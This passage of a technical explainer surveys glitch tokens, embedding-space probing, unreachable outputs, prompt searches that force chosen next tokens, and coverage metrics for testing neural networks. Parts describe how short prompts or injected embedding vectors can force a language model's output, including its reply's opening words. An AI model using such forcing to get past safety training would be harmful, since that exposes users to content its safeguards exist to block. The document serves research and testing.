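A single document can also create tokens. The text used to train the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, is public. Land and Bartolo found two files in it that had each produced several under-trained tokens. One repeats a very long made-up variable name, and the other lists solutions to a word game, including Swiss German words. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts make up 44 per cent of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens, and attributed many of them to a few large code collections.

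The way a tokenizer merges text also affects how many tokens are under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers of similar size, built from the same text, that shared the first 90 per cent of their vocabulary. One filled the rest with more pieces of words, and the other with sequences of several words. Models trained with the second had far fewer under-trained tokens.

### What newer models show

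GPT-5's weights are private, but it uses the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, another OpenAI model, whose weights are public. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) uses this to find text that GPT-5 has trouble with. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. It had evidently learned something about the token's meaning, but not how to reproduce the token.

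About 936 of gpt-oss's 200,000 tokens had very short embeddings. Nearly all were reserved tokens or single bytes that don't occur in normal text. Some of the strangest tokens, including Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, had unusually long embeddings. Finke asked several models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. The GPT models recognised some and failed on many others, while Claude 4 answered correctly every time. Searching only for short embeddings would have missed these failures.

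A commenter on Finke's article warned that an embedding's length reflects several influences. An unusual embedding can even indicate too much training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of objectionable words strongly reflected in the output weights of a small Qwen model, and attributed them to over-representation in the training text.

Asking a model to repeat every token avoids this problem. Willison (2025) describes a search of this kind across the 128,000-token vocabulary of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The models treated the token " Nameeee" as emoji or mathematics.

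*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the full vocabularies of ten models on three tasks: repeating a token, spelling it and counting its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one task on 17.2 per cent of tokens, and the much newer Qwen3.8-27B did so on 11.9 per cent. These rates are far higher than Land and Bartolo's because the test is broader. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, so many of these tokens may have had plenty of training.

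Tang and colleagues also repaired failing tokens without changing the model, using software that replaces each one with shorter tokens that spell the same text. One failing token was "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library, which the model treated as a game about building forts. The replacement fixed 85 per cent of the failing tokens on average, so most failures came from how the text was divided rather than from the text itself. This result doesn't prove that the original tokens were under-trained, because shorter tokens also make letters easier to count.

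All these scans test each token in only a few settings. Testing every pair of tokens in Qwen3.8's vocabulary of 248,320 would take about 62 billion runs for each prompt template and would still miss failures that depend on three tokens.

### Vectors that belong to no token

The vocabulary occupies only isolated points in the space of possible embeddings. Someone with a model's weights can insert any other list of numbers, or *vector*, where an embedding would go. Watkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, did this with GPT-J, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers:

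1. Average all the token embeddings to find their mean.
2. Choose a distance and a random direction, and move that far from the mean.
3. Insert the resulting vector as the missing word in "A typical definition of '…' would be".
4. Record the reply, always taking the token with the highest logit.

Watkins sampled 100 vectors at each of 112 distances from the mean. These distances ranged from 0.018 to about 22,000, whereas 95 per cent of the tokens are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the mean. The same few themes recurred in the definitions.

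| Distance from the mean | Common definitions |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A person who is, or isn't, a member of a group |
| About 1 | Group membership, authority, states of being, the ability to do something |
| 2 to 200 | Small, round or pointed objects, holes, pieces of metal or cloth, animals and plants |
| Above 500 | A member of a group whose members have something in common |

The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10 from the mean, much farther out than any token. Watkins tentatively described the pattern as a primitive "ontology", a set of basic categories arranged in layers around the mean.

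Watkins also thought at first that the tokens occupied an unusual zone where two shells intersect, one around zero and one around the mean. Commenters replied that random points in a high-dimensional space would show the same pattern. The mean is 1.718 from zero. If every token were 1 away from the mean in an unrelated direction, it would be about √(1.718² + 1²) = 1.99 from zero and √2 = 1.41 from any other token. The measured averages were close to these values, at about 2 and 1.42, and Watkins accepted the correction. Likewise, a random vector at distance 1 from the mean is still about 1.4 from nearly every token, so random sampling almost never lands close to one.

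### Moving along lines

In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins explored the space around real tokens by moving along straight lines. One line starts at the mean and passes through " broccoli" at a distance of about 1. GPT-J described a vegetable at almost every point tested between 0.53 and 145 from the mean. Just below 0.53 it described a member of the British royal family, and near the mean and beyond 145 it described members or non-members of a group. The region that GPT-J treats as broccoli therefore extends far in this direction.

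On the line from " radio" to " laundry", GPT-J's definition was about broadcasting for the first half. It changed to a place for buying and selling at 60 per cent of the way and to a place for washing clothes at 70 per cent. Most pairs had a similarly sharp boundary, though a few produced a mixture. Between " Laos" and " trumpet", for example, GPT-J described a trumpet-like instrument used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

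Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that models including Llama 3 and Mistral give such intermediate vectors meanings distinct from both tokens. They also changed how much a token counts by multiplying its weight in the attention calculation by a "duration", normally 1. When they shortened the durations of four repetitions of "apple" in a sentence and asked how many fruits it mentioned, Llama 3's answer varied between 1 and 4. The answers stayed coherent even though training had never included a fraction of a token.

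### Do the definitions describe the vectors?

In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, Watkins (2024) repeated the random sampling on fifteen more models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM families. Group membership was again the most common theme. Nine of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, produced the exact definition "a person who is not a member of the clergy". Eight defined a vector as someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

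Some commenters suspected that *layer normalization* played a role. The model rescales a vector to a standard size before each layer uses it, so making a vector 100 times longer hardly changes the first layer's input. This may help explain why definitions persist over long distances, but not why they change again further out. Between distances of 94 and 400 on the broccoli line, the vector's direction changes by less than one degree, yet the definition switches from a vegetable to a group member. The definition may switch because each layer adds its result to the original vector, and a result of ordinary size hardly affects a vector hundreds of times longer than usual.

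Watkins replied by asking models to define an empty pair of quotation marks. Several gave the same kinds of answer, including answers about the clergy and the Latter-day Saints, although the prompt contained only ordinary tokens. Watkins concluded that layer normalization can't be central. The result also weakens the idea of an ontology in the embedding space, because these answers may be the models' default guesses when they lack information.

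The definitions also depend on the wording of the prompt. With "According to the dictionary, '…' means", about 90 per cent of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'", and the groups disappeared. At larger distances, the themes largely matched those from the first prompt, so the vectors may have more influence there.

Another commenter blamed always choosing the most likely token. Each word in "a person who is not a member of" is a likely continuation of the words before it, even if the whole phrase is an unlikely definition. The base version of GPT-4 gave similar answers to the empty prompt when its tokens were chosen with some randomness, but not with the full randomness the commenter proposed.

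The themes could also partly reflect selective reading. Watkins chose the keywords for each theme after inspecting the definitions, and some themes overlap. Watkins told a reader that "group membership" covers every definition containing "member", including "not a member".

A stronger test would fix the themes in advance, sample replies with full randomness and use several prompts that don't ask for a definition. It would also compare random vectors with the empty prompt and with invented words. If the themes were equally common in all three, they would come from the model's default guesses. If the themes still varied with distance among vectors of the same length, the vectors themselves would have to play a part.

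### Inputs that can't be typed

Under-trained tokens and vectors between tokens can have similar effects. When Watkins asked GPT-3 to define the token " guiActiveUn", it described a person who isn't a member of a particular group. This makes sense if training had barely moved the token's embedding, which would then be close to a random vector with a token assigned to it.

The token " guiActiveUn" has a spelling, so anyone can type it, and such tokens may also appear by accident in a username, a product name or a piece of code. A vector between two tokens has no spelling, so it can only reach the model through software that bypasses the tokenizer. Some tokens can't be reached through text either. Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models that no text would produce, because the tokenizer always encodes those emoji in another way. A service that accepts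 only text is safe from inputs that text can't produce, but one that accepts token numbers or embeddings directly is not.

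## Are there outputs that no input can produce?

In the eight-input network, no input gives the output (0,1). A language model can also have impossible outputs, sometimes entirely because of its last step, which multiplies the final hidden state by an output vector for each token to get the logits.

### A token that can never rank first

Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers, x and y, and its vocabulary has four tokens.

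| Token | Output vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | x + y |
| B | (−1, 1) | y − x |
| C | (0, −1) | −y |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 |

For D to have the strictly highest logit, the other three logits must all be negative. If x + y and y − x are both negative, their sum, 2y, is negative, so y is negative. But then C's logit, −y, is positive. So no hidden state gives D the strictly highest logit, whatever the earlier layers do.

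On a graph, the vectors of A, B and C form a triangle with D inside it. Any point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and D is a quarter of A, a quarter of B and half of C. D's logit is the same weighted average of the other three logits, so it can't be higher than all of them. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved this for any number of words and dimensions. If a word's vector lies inside the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors, some other word always scores at least as high.

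D can still appear if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. D's probability peaks at 26 per cent, when x is 0 and y is about −0.35, but C then has 37 per cent. Some models add a bias to each logit. If D had a bias of 0.5, it would rank first, but only within a small triangle around the point where x and y are both 0.

The same limit applies to whole rankings. Four tokens can be ranked in 24 orders, but a hidden state of two numbers can produce only 12 of them. Each of the six pairs of tokens ties along a line through the origin, and these six lines divide the plane into 12 sectors, each with its own order. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) explains that changing the weights changes which orders are possible but not how many.

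### Searches of real models

Demeter and colleagues looked for words inside the hull in two kinds of small language model, AWD-LSTM and Mixture of Softmaxes. They found each word's highest probability anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest of these values in each group.

| Model | Numbers in hidden state | Words classed as inside | Average highest probability, inside | Average highest probability, other words |
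|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% |

The counts are weak evidence of how common such words are, because the search was approximate and the researchers set it to class at least 1,000 words as inside. A word that is really inside can't have a probability above 50 per cent, since another word is always at least as likely. The 40 per cent average in the last row therefore suggests that the search misclassified some words. The much larger gaps in the other rows are better evidence that the effect is real in small models.

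Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test, which also allows for biases:

1. Use the token's own output vector as the hidden state, because this usually gives the token a high logit.
2. If another token scores higher, reflect the hidden state across the boundary where the two tokens tie. Repeat this up to 2,500 times.
3. If the token still hasn't ranked first, use a linear program to find a hidden state that puts it first or prove that there is none. Each number in the hidden state must be between −100 and 100.

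| Models | Tested | With tokens that can never rank first |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, including BERT and GPT-2 | 7 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 13 |
| Other translation models | 111 | 0 |

The 13 models had 427 different tokens of this kind. Most were single characters, and others were strings of odd symbols. Only two were recognisable word stems. One of them, "erecti", came from unusual ways of splitting rare or misspelled medical words. A translation model can usually build the same word from other tokens, so the researchers expect little effect on quality. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the researchers' code to two more language models and found no such tokens.

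Large models probably avoid the problem because their hidden states have so many dimensions. For 10,000 tokens with random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no blocked tokens once the hidden state has more than about 30 dimensions, and real models have hundreds or thousands. Training still makes some difference. In three translation models that differed only in their random starting weights, 3, 8 and 366 tokens needed the linear program.

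This test assumes that the hidden state can take any value. A token that fails can never rank first, but a token that passes may still be unreachable if the earlier layers never produce a hidden state that ranks it first. Every token in GPT-2 passed, but GPT-2 XL almost never repeats the under-trained tokens described earlier when asked to. If GPT-2 XL would also pass, the cause is the earlier layers or the choice of prompts, not the output vectors.

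### What larger vocabularies change

Every token can be reachable even when a model has far more tokens than dimensions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that, with suitable weights, a hidden state of two numbers is enough to rank the right token first for any vocabulary size. One way is to space the tokens' output vectors evenly around a circle. A hidden state that points in the same direction as a token's vector then gives that token the highest logit. But with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens on a circle of radius 1, the hidden state would need a length of about 130 million to put a token's logit just 1 above its neighbours'.

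Training may also fail to find weights that work. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 576 numbers in its hidden state on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. The model learned the language easily when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 symbols it didn't learn it properly at any learning rate they tried, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times in the training data. They attribute the failure to the last layer, which passes a correction for every logit back through far fewer numbers. In several families of real language models, this layer lost 95 to 99 per cent of the correction, measured by its length.

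Some probability distributions are also impossible. If four output vectors form a square around the origin, two neighbouring tokens can share first place, but whenever two opposite tokens score equally, at least one of the others scores at least as high. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that the hidden state needs at least 2k numbers for every possible set of k tokens to be able to share nearly all the probability equally. The smallest GPT-2 has a hidden state of 768 numbers, so k can be at most 384. Few sentences have that many equally good next words. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even random output vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the top tokens.

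### Which networks can produce every hidden state?

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* examines the layers before this last step. It calls a design "almost always surjective" if, for all weights except a set with no volume, the network can produce every output except a set with no volume.

| Building block | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Any continuous function with Pre-LayerNorm | Yes |
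| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Yes |
| Standard attention alone | No |
| Two-layer ReLU or GELU network alone | No |

In *Pre-LayerNorm*, the usual arrangement in modern transformers, a block applies its calculation to a layer-normalized copy of its input, then adds the result to the original input. The normalized copy has a limited size, so what the block adds does too.

When the input is a single number, such a block computes g(x) = x + c(x), where c is continuous and stays between, say, −3 and 3. The output is at most 10 at x = 7 and at least 10 at x = 13. Since g is continuous, it must equal 10 somewhere from x = 7 to x = 13. The same argument works for any other target output.

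For longer lists of numbers, the proof rewrites the equation as x = 10 − c(x). The right-hand side maps every number from 7 to 13 to a number in the same range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function from a ball into itself, in any number of dimensions, maps at least one point to itself. That point is the input we need. A chain of surjective blocks is also surjective, so the result extends to a stack of transformer blocks like those in GPT models.

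The proof depends on adding the original input to the output. Without it, a network such as 2 × ReLU(x) + 1 can never output less than 1. Small changes to the weights don't remove this kind of limit, so the weights that make some outputs unreachable fill a nonzero volume of weight space. Replacing ReLU with GELU, whose minimum is about −0.17, only lowers the limit to about 0.66. In standard attention, some weights give a large input so little attention that it can't make the output large. Retention omits the step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1. With one number per token, its first output is a constant times the cube of the input, and cubes take every real value.

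The theorem also covers other kinds of network. For image generators that turn random noise into a picture without adding more noise along the way, almost any picture has some starting noise that produces it. For one common design of robot controller, almost any sequence of movements has a sequence of sensor readings that would cause it.

### From vectors to typed prompts

Token D can't rank first even if the network is surjective, because no hidden state gives it the highest score. For tokens that can rank first, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* tested the theorem on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 news articles, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. It found input vectors that produce all 45. It concludes that a model's producing a copyrighted sentence doesn't prove it was trained on that sentence, especially if the input was unusual.

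Those inputs were free vectors, not the embeddings of real tokens. There are finitely many prompts but infinitely many possible hidden states, so in exact arithmetic typed text can reach almost none of those states. This counting argument doesn't apply to next tokens, because GPT-2 has vastly more possible prompts than tokens.

There are too few short prompts to produce every longer reply. If the software always picks the token with the highest logit, each prompt has exactly one reply, so prompts of up to ten tokens can produce at most about one in 50,000 of the possible 11-token replies. Nearly all possible 11-token replies are gibberish, and the count doesn't identify any particular text as unreachable. It also doesn't rule out producing a text by asking the model to repeat it, because that prompt is longer than the text.

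*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* also proves a limit on a simplified form of text generation, in which each output vector becomes the next input. In the one-number example, if the first output is 10, the second must be between 7 and 13, so no prompt can produce 10 followed by 20. Real language models feed back the embedding of the chosen token instead, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

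Even if some input produces a given output, it may be impractical to find. For small networks, the preimage methods described earlier can sometimes find it. But Froese and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network with one output is surjective is NP-hard, so, as with injectivity, no fast method can settle every case unless P = NP. If such a network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the network can produce every number if it has one positive and one negative output. Proving that it isn't surjective therefore means proving that its output is never positive or that it is never negative, which is an ordinary task for a verifier.

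*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* takes its results as evidence that safety training alone can't be a sufficient defence. This argument is strongest for systems that let an attacker control continuous inputs, such as a robot's camera images, and weaker for a chatbot that accepts only text. Surjectivity isn't in itself a sign of danger, because a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective. If an attacker must already know a harmful text to make a model repeat it, they learn nothing new, but forcing just the opening words of a reply could lead the model to add information the attacker didn't have.

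### Which next tokens can a short prompt force?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied typed inputs directly. They took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely next token when placed before the passage. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, and the table shows the results for Falcon-7b.

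| Target token | Reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.16% |
| One of the 75 the model considered most likely | 89.39% |
| Picked evenly from the whole ranking | 46.43% |

The first result, which covers 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, is the least surprising because a language model often ranks the real next token highly anyway. The last row is more informative about the whole vocabulary. Prompts of four tokens or fewer moved some of the least likely tokens to first place. Among the tokens the search reached, the original rank made little difference to how long the prompt had to be. A token that is very unlikely after one passage may therefore become likely when someone adds a few words.

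All these percentages are lower limits, because a search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens by the researchers' count, which allows about 10^48 ten-token prompts. The targets the search missed may be reachable with a better search or a longer prompt, or they may not be reachable at all.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a condition under which no prompt of k tokens can make an attention layer produce a given target vector. The layer's output combines a contribution from the fixed passage with one from the prompt. To reach the target, the prompt has to cancel the part of the passage's contribution that points away from the target. It can cancel at most kγ, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the maximum size of the prompt's embeddings. If the unwanted part is larger than kγ, the target is unreachable with k tokens.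 This condition applies to a single attention layer, so it doesn't show whether the 54 per cent of evenly picked targets that the search missed in Falcon-7b are unreachable.

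## How can a tester measure what has been missed?

A failed search for a prompt doesn't prove that no prompt works. Similarly, if a network passes every test, it may have no faults, or the tester may have skipped the inputs that trigger them. In the eight-input network, the tester could list the four inputs left out. For larger input spaces, testers measure how many of the network's units the tests activate, which combinations of input features the tests include, or how often the tests still produce new kinds of result.

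### Counting active units

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, because a fault in a line that never runs can't show up. This figure is almost useless for a neural network. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that in most of the systems they tested, one random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the units. They proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

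Even full neuron coverage can leave most of an input space untested. In the eight-input network, the input 110 switches on both units, so a single test gives 100 per cent coverage but leaves the other seven inputs untested. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that testers can still find unusual behaviour in larger networks after neuron coverage reaches 100 per cent.

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around this measure, looks for errors without needing anyone to label the inputs:

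1. Start with an input on which several networks trained for the same task agree, such as a photograph that all of them label as a car.
2. Use gradients to adjust the input so that one network's answer moves away from the others' and more units become active.
3. Keep the input realistic, for instance by limiting pixels to their normal range.
4. If the networks now disagree, report a likely error, since they can't all be right.

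The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One self-driving network correctly steered left in one image, but steered right, into a guard rail, when the image was slightly darker. The generated inputs also had 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones. But the second step searches directly for disagreement, so the errors alone don't show that coverage helped to find them.

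Later measures divide the units' activity more finely, often by comparing it with the range of outputs each unit produced on the training data. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied seven measures to language models. The table shows the average coverage that 5,000 correctly classified texts achieved in BERT, an early Google language model.

| Measure | What counts as covered | Coverage |
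|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | Units that exceed the threshold | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Units that exceed the threshold | 83.0% |
| K-multisection coverage, 100 sections | Sections of each unit's training range that contain an output | 93.0% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs beyond either end of the training range | 49.6% |
| Causal coverage | Connections between units that a statistical test can recover from their activity | 2.7% |

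The same number of texts covers everything or almost nothing, depending on the measure. None of the resulting percentages is the share of the input space that the tester has tried.

In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted a stricter rule from conventional software testing. One version requires a pair of tests between which only one unit in a layer changes sign, causing a unit in the next layer to change sign too. Checking this for 5,000 texts means comparing about 12.5 million pairs, and Ren and colleagues left it out because of the computation required.

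### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Early evidence for these measures came largely from adversarial examples, which tended to raise coverage when testers added them to a test set. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) suspected that testers were finding faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because coverage was high. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the fine divisions that such measures create, while natural inputs were very sparse. A tester who searches for adversarial examples can therefore find them almost anywhere, whether coverage is high or low.

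In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the connection by deliberately raising coverage. They altered sets of 100 images with one of two standard attacks, to which they added a term that rewards more even activity among the units in a layer. This produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. They then calculated how strongly neuron coverage, at four thresholds, correlated with three properties of a good test set. For each property, the table counts the results out of 64 correlations, where "strong" means at least 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1.

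| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs the network gets wrong | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images look | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes | 3 | 21 |

Both strong correlations with errors came from the same network under the same attack. Under the other attack, the corresponding correlations for that network were slightly negative.

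The third property reveals a shortcut, because some classes activate more units than others and a search can raise coverage by pushing every image towards one of those classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then labelled 45 per cent of the images as 8, the digit with the highest initial coverage.

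As the team gave more weight to coverage, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 to 35 per cent. Some of that fall is unsurprising, because the search was optimising for two goals at once. The study is good evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but it doesn't show whether low coverage can be a sign of gaps in an ordinary test set.

Other work supports this. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, describes earlier experiments by Yan and colleagues in which a coverage-driven method found fewer defects and improved robustness less than a gradient-based one.

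*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a more basic objection. The units reflect what the network learned from its training data, so high coverage may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. If the training images contained no snow, the network may have no unit that responds to snow, and a test set without snow could still reach 100 per cent coverage. Neuron coverage is therefore a poor way to detect an untrained region. *Surprise adequacy* is more suitable because it measures how far the network's activity on a test input is from its activity on the training data, although an unfamiliar input can still produce familiar activity.

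### Attempts to repair the measure

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) acknowledged that neuron coverage is only weakly linked to test quality and proposed *neural coverage* (NLC) to replace it. NLC measures how widely the outputs of a layer's units vary, and how they vary together, without using a threshold.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) reply in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that adding tests should never lower coverage, a basic property that NLC lacks. Suppose a unit outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, so the four tests get a lower coverage score than the first two alone.

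Yuan and colleagues tried to fix this by ignoring any input that would lower the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the result is 62.5, but if they come last, they are ignored and the result is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, and in one network the lowest value was 10.42 per cent below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total, so the other layers had little effect on the result. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

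Kim and colleagues also defend coverage against some of its critics. A test set made up entirely of edge cases may find many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested, so a measure of what is missing need not correlate with the number of faults found. But it should at least respond to variety in the test set. Ren and colleagues tested how such measures respond to both variety and errors.

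Researchers made two altered versions of each text, one with a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How", and one with a similar change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". In models of the same type as GPT-2, the harmless changes raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the harmful ones by 22.1. The difference averaged about 0.3 points across all models and measures. Coverage rose mainly because the texts were new, whether or not the model got them wrong.

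The measures did better at detecting variety. Coverage rose as expected in 26 of 33 comparisons when the texts were more spread out, and in 30 of 33 when they were more evenly divided among categories. Using neuron coverage to guide the creation of new tests increased the number of adversarial texts by less than 5 per cent. For a language model, neuron coverage can be a rough check that a test set isn't too uniform, but it requires access to the model's internals, and a tester can often check variety more easily by looking at the texts themselves.

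### Ten features in six tests

Testers can also describe inputs by features that people recognise. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a road scene, such as whether it is night, whether it is raining and whether the street lights are on. They have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. *Combinatorial testing* reduces the work by covering every combination of values for small groups of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 180 to cover. Six tests are enough:

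| Test | Features 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0000000000 |
| 2 | 1111110000 |
| 3 | 1110001110 |
| 4 | 1001101101 |
| 5 | 0101011011 |
| 6 | 0010110111 |

Each feature is present in three of the last five tests, and no two features have the same three. Any two groups of three tests chosen from five share at least one test, so every pair of features occurs together at least once. Because the groups differ, each feature in a pair also occurs without the other. The first test covers the case where both are absent. Six random tests would cover only about 148 of the 180 pairs of values on average.

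Pair coverage can miss faults that depend on three or more features. The six tests cover only 660 of the 960 three-feature combinations of values. If the first three features are night, rain and street lights, no test has a rainy night without street lights. The tests cover 0.6 per cent of the combinations of values for all the features, and testing a pair of values once can't show how often the network fails on inputs with that pair.

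The list of features also limits what coverage can measure. A fault caused by glare from a wet road will go undetected if nobody thought to list glare. A single feature can also be broad, as "rain" covers everything from drizzle to a downpour. Some combinations of features may be impossible, so a tester needs to remove them from the total before calculating coverage.

Kim and colleagues describe *input domain coverage*, which gets its features from a network instead of a person. The network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and combinatorial testing measures which combinations of those numbers the tests include. The researchers report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. But its features may have no obvious meaning, so it can be hard to turn a missing combination into a new test.

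### Maps with empty cells

A tester can place inputs on a grid whose axes are measurable features, as the 2021 tool DeepHyperion does, instead of listing combinations. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) gives brightness and slant as example features for handwritten digits, and the bends in the road and the car's distance from the centre of its lane for a self-driving system. If brightness and slant are each divided into ten ranges, the grid has 100 cells. An empty cell might mean that the tests include no faint digit leaning far to the left. The tester can then try to create one, although some cells may stay empty because no real digit has that combination of features.

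DeepHyperion needs experts to choose and measure the features, and a generator that can produce inputs with particular values. De Vita and colleagues built TOPOMAP to make a map automatically from existing data:

1. Compress each input into a shorter list of numbers. For a digit image, 784 pixel values become 86 numbers.
2. Sort the lists into clusters of similar inputs. These are clusters in the ordinary statistical sense and need not share an output.
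3. Train a separate network to tell from the original inputs which cluster each one belongs to.
4. Try other ways of compressing and clustering, and keep the map on which this network best separates the two clusters that are hardest to tell apart.

The map doesn't depend on the network under test, so testers can reuse it for other networks. People recognised the clusters less reliably than the network in the third step did. In a study with 80 participants, people matched images to the correct one of two clusters 67 per cent of the time for digits and 62 per cent for small photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

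To find out whether failures concentrate in certain clusters, the researchers used networks with deliberate faults, such as missing training data or an unsuitable learning rate. A group of test inputs exposes a fault if the faulty networks do significantly worse on it than the normal ones over 20 rounds of training. The table shows how much of the test data the researchers' chosen clusters contained, and how often a random selection of the same size exposed the same faults.

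| Data | Clusters in the map | Test data needed | Success of random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90 | 2.5% | 42% |
| Small photographs | 40 | 5.0% | 74% |
| Voice recordings | 40 | 3.6% | 49% |
| News articles | 138 | 10.1% | 41% |
| Road images | 9 | 30.3% | 88% |
| Images of eyes | 27 | 4.0% | 99% |

The researchers added clusters until they had exposed every fault, starting with those where the faulty network made the most additional errors. This took 9 per cent of the data on average, and random selections of that size exposed 65 per cent of the faults. Someone testing for an unknown fault wouldn't have that ranking of clusters, so the result is evidence that failures are concentrated, but not that a tester can know in advance where to look. For the images of eyes, failures were so widespread that their concentration hardly mattered.

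Knowing one fault did help expose similar ones. For digits, a group of clusters chosen for one version of a fault exposed at least half of that fault's versions 97 per cent of the time, and all of them 39 per cent.

The two kinds of map reveal different gaps. Every cluster in TOPOMAP contains inputs already collected, so the map can show where tests are few but not which inputs the data lacks. DeepHyperion's axes are set before there is any data, so its grid can have empty cells where inputs are missing.

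### How likely is the next output to be new?

Even without a map, a random sample contains evidence about what is missing. The probability that the next sample will be of a kind not yet seen is called the *missing mass*. The *Good–Turing estimate* of it is

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of samples.

Suppose a tester collects 10,000 outputs from random inputs, and 4,900 of them occur only once. The estimated chance that the next output will be new is 4,900 ÷ 10,000, or 49 per cent.

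Removing one sample at a time shows why. If the removed output occurs nowhere else, it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. This happens for 4,900 of the 10,000 samples. With a sample this large, the estimate is usually within a percentage point or two of the true value.

Small samples can be misleading. The four tests of the eight-input network gave (0,0) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. If the tests had been chosen at random, the estimate of what they had missed would have been 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent, although the network has no other outputs.

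A tester can't tell from the missing mass how many different outputs remain unseen. A missing mass of 49 per cent could consist of 490,000 outputs with a probability of one in a million each, or 490 million with a probability of one in a billion each. Unreachable outputs add nothing to the missing mass, so a tester can't use an estimate close to zero to tell whether an unseen output is unreachable or just very rare.

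The Good–Turing estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the 1,250 replies with metaphors about time in *Artificial Hivemind* all differ slightly in wording, and each exact text counts as a kind, the estimate is 100 per cent. If a reader instead groups the replies by metaphor and finds, say, ten metaphors that occur only once, the estimate is 10 ÷ 1,250, or 0.8 per cent.

### What a run without failures can show

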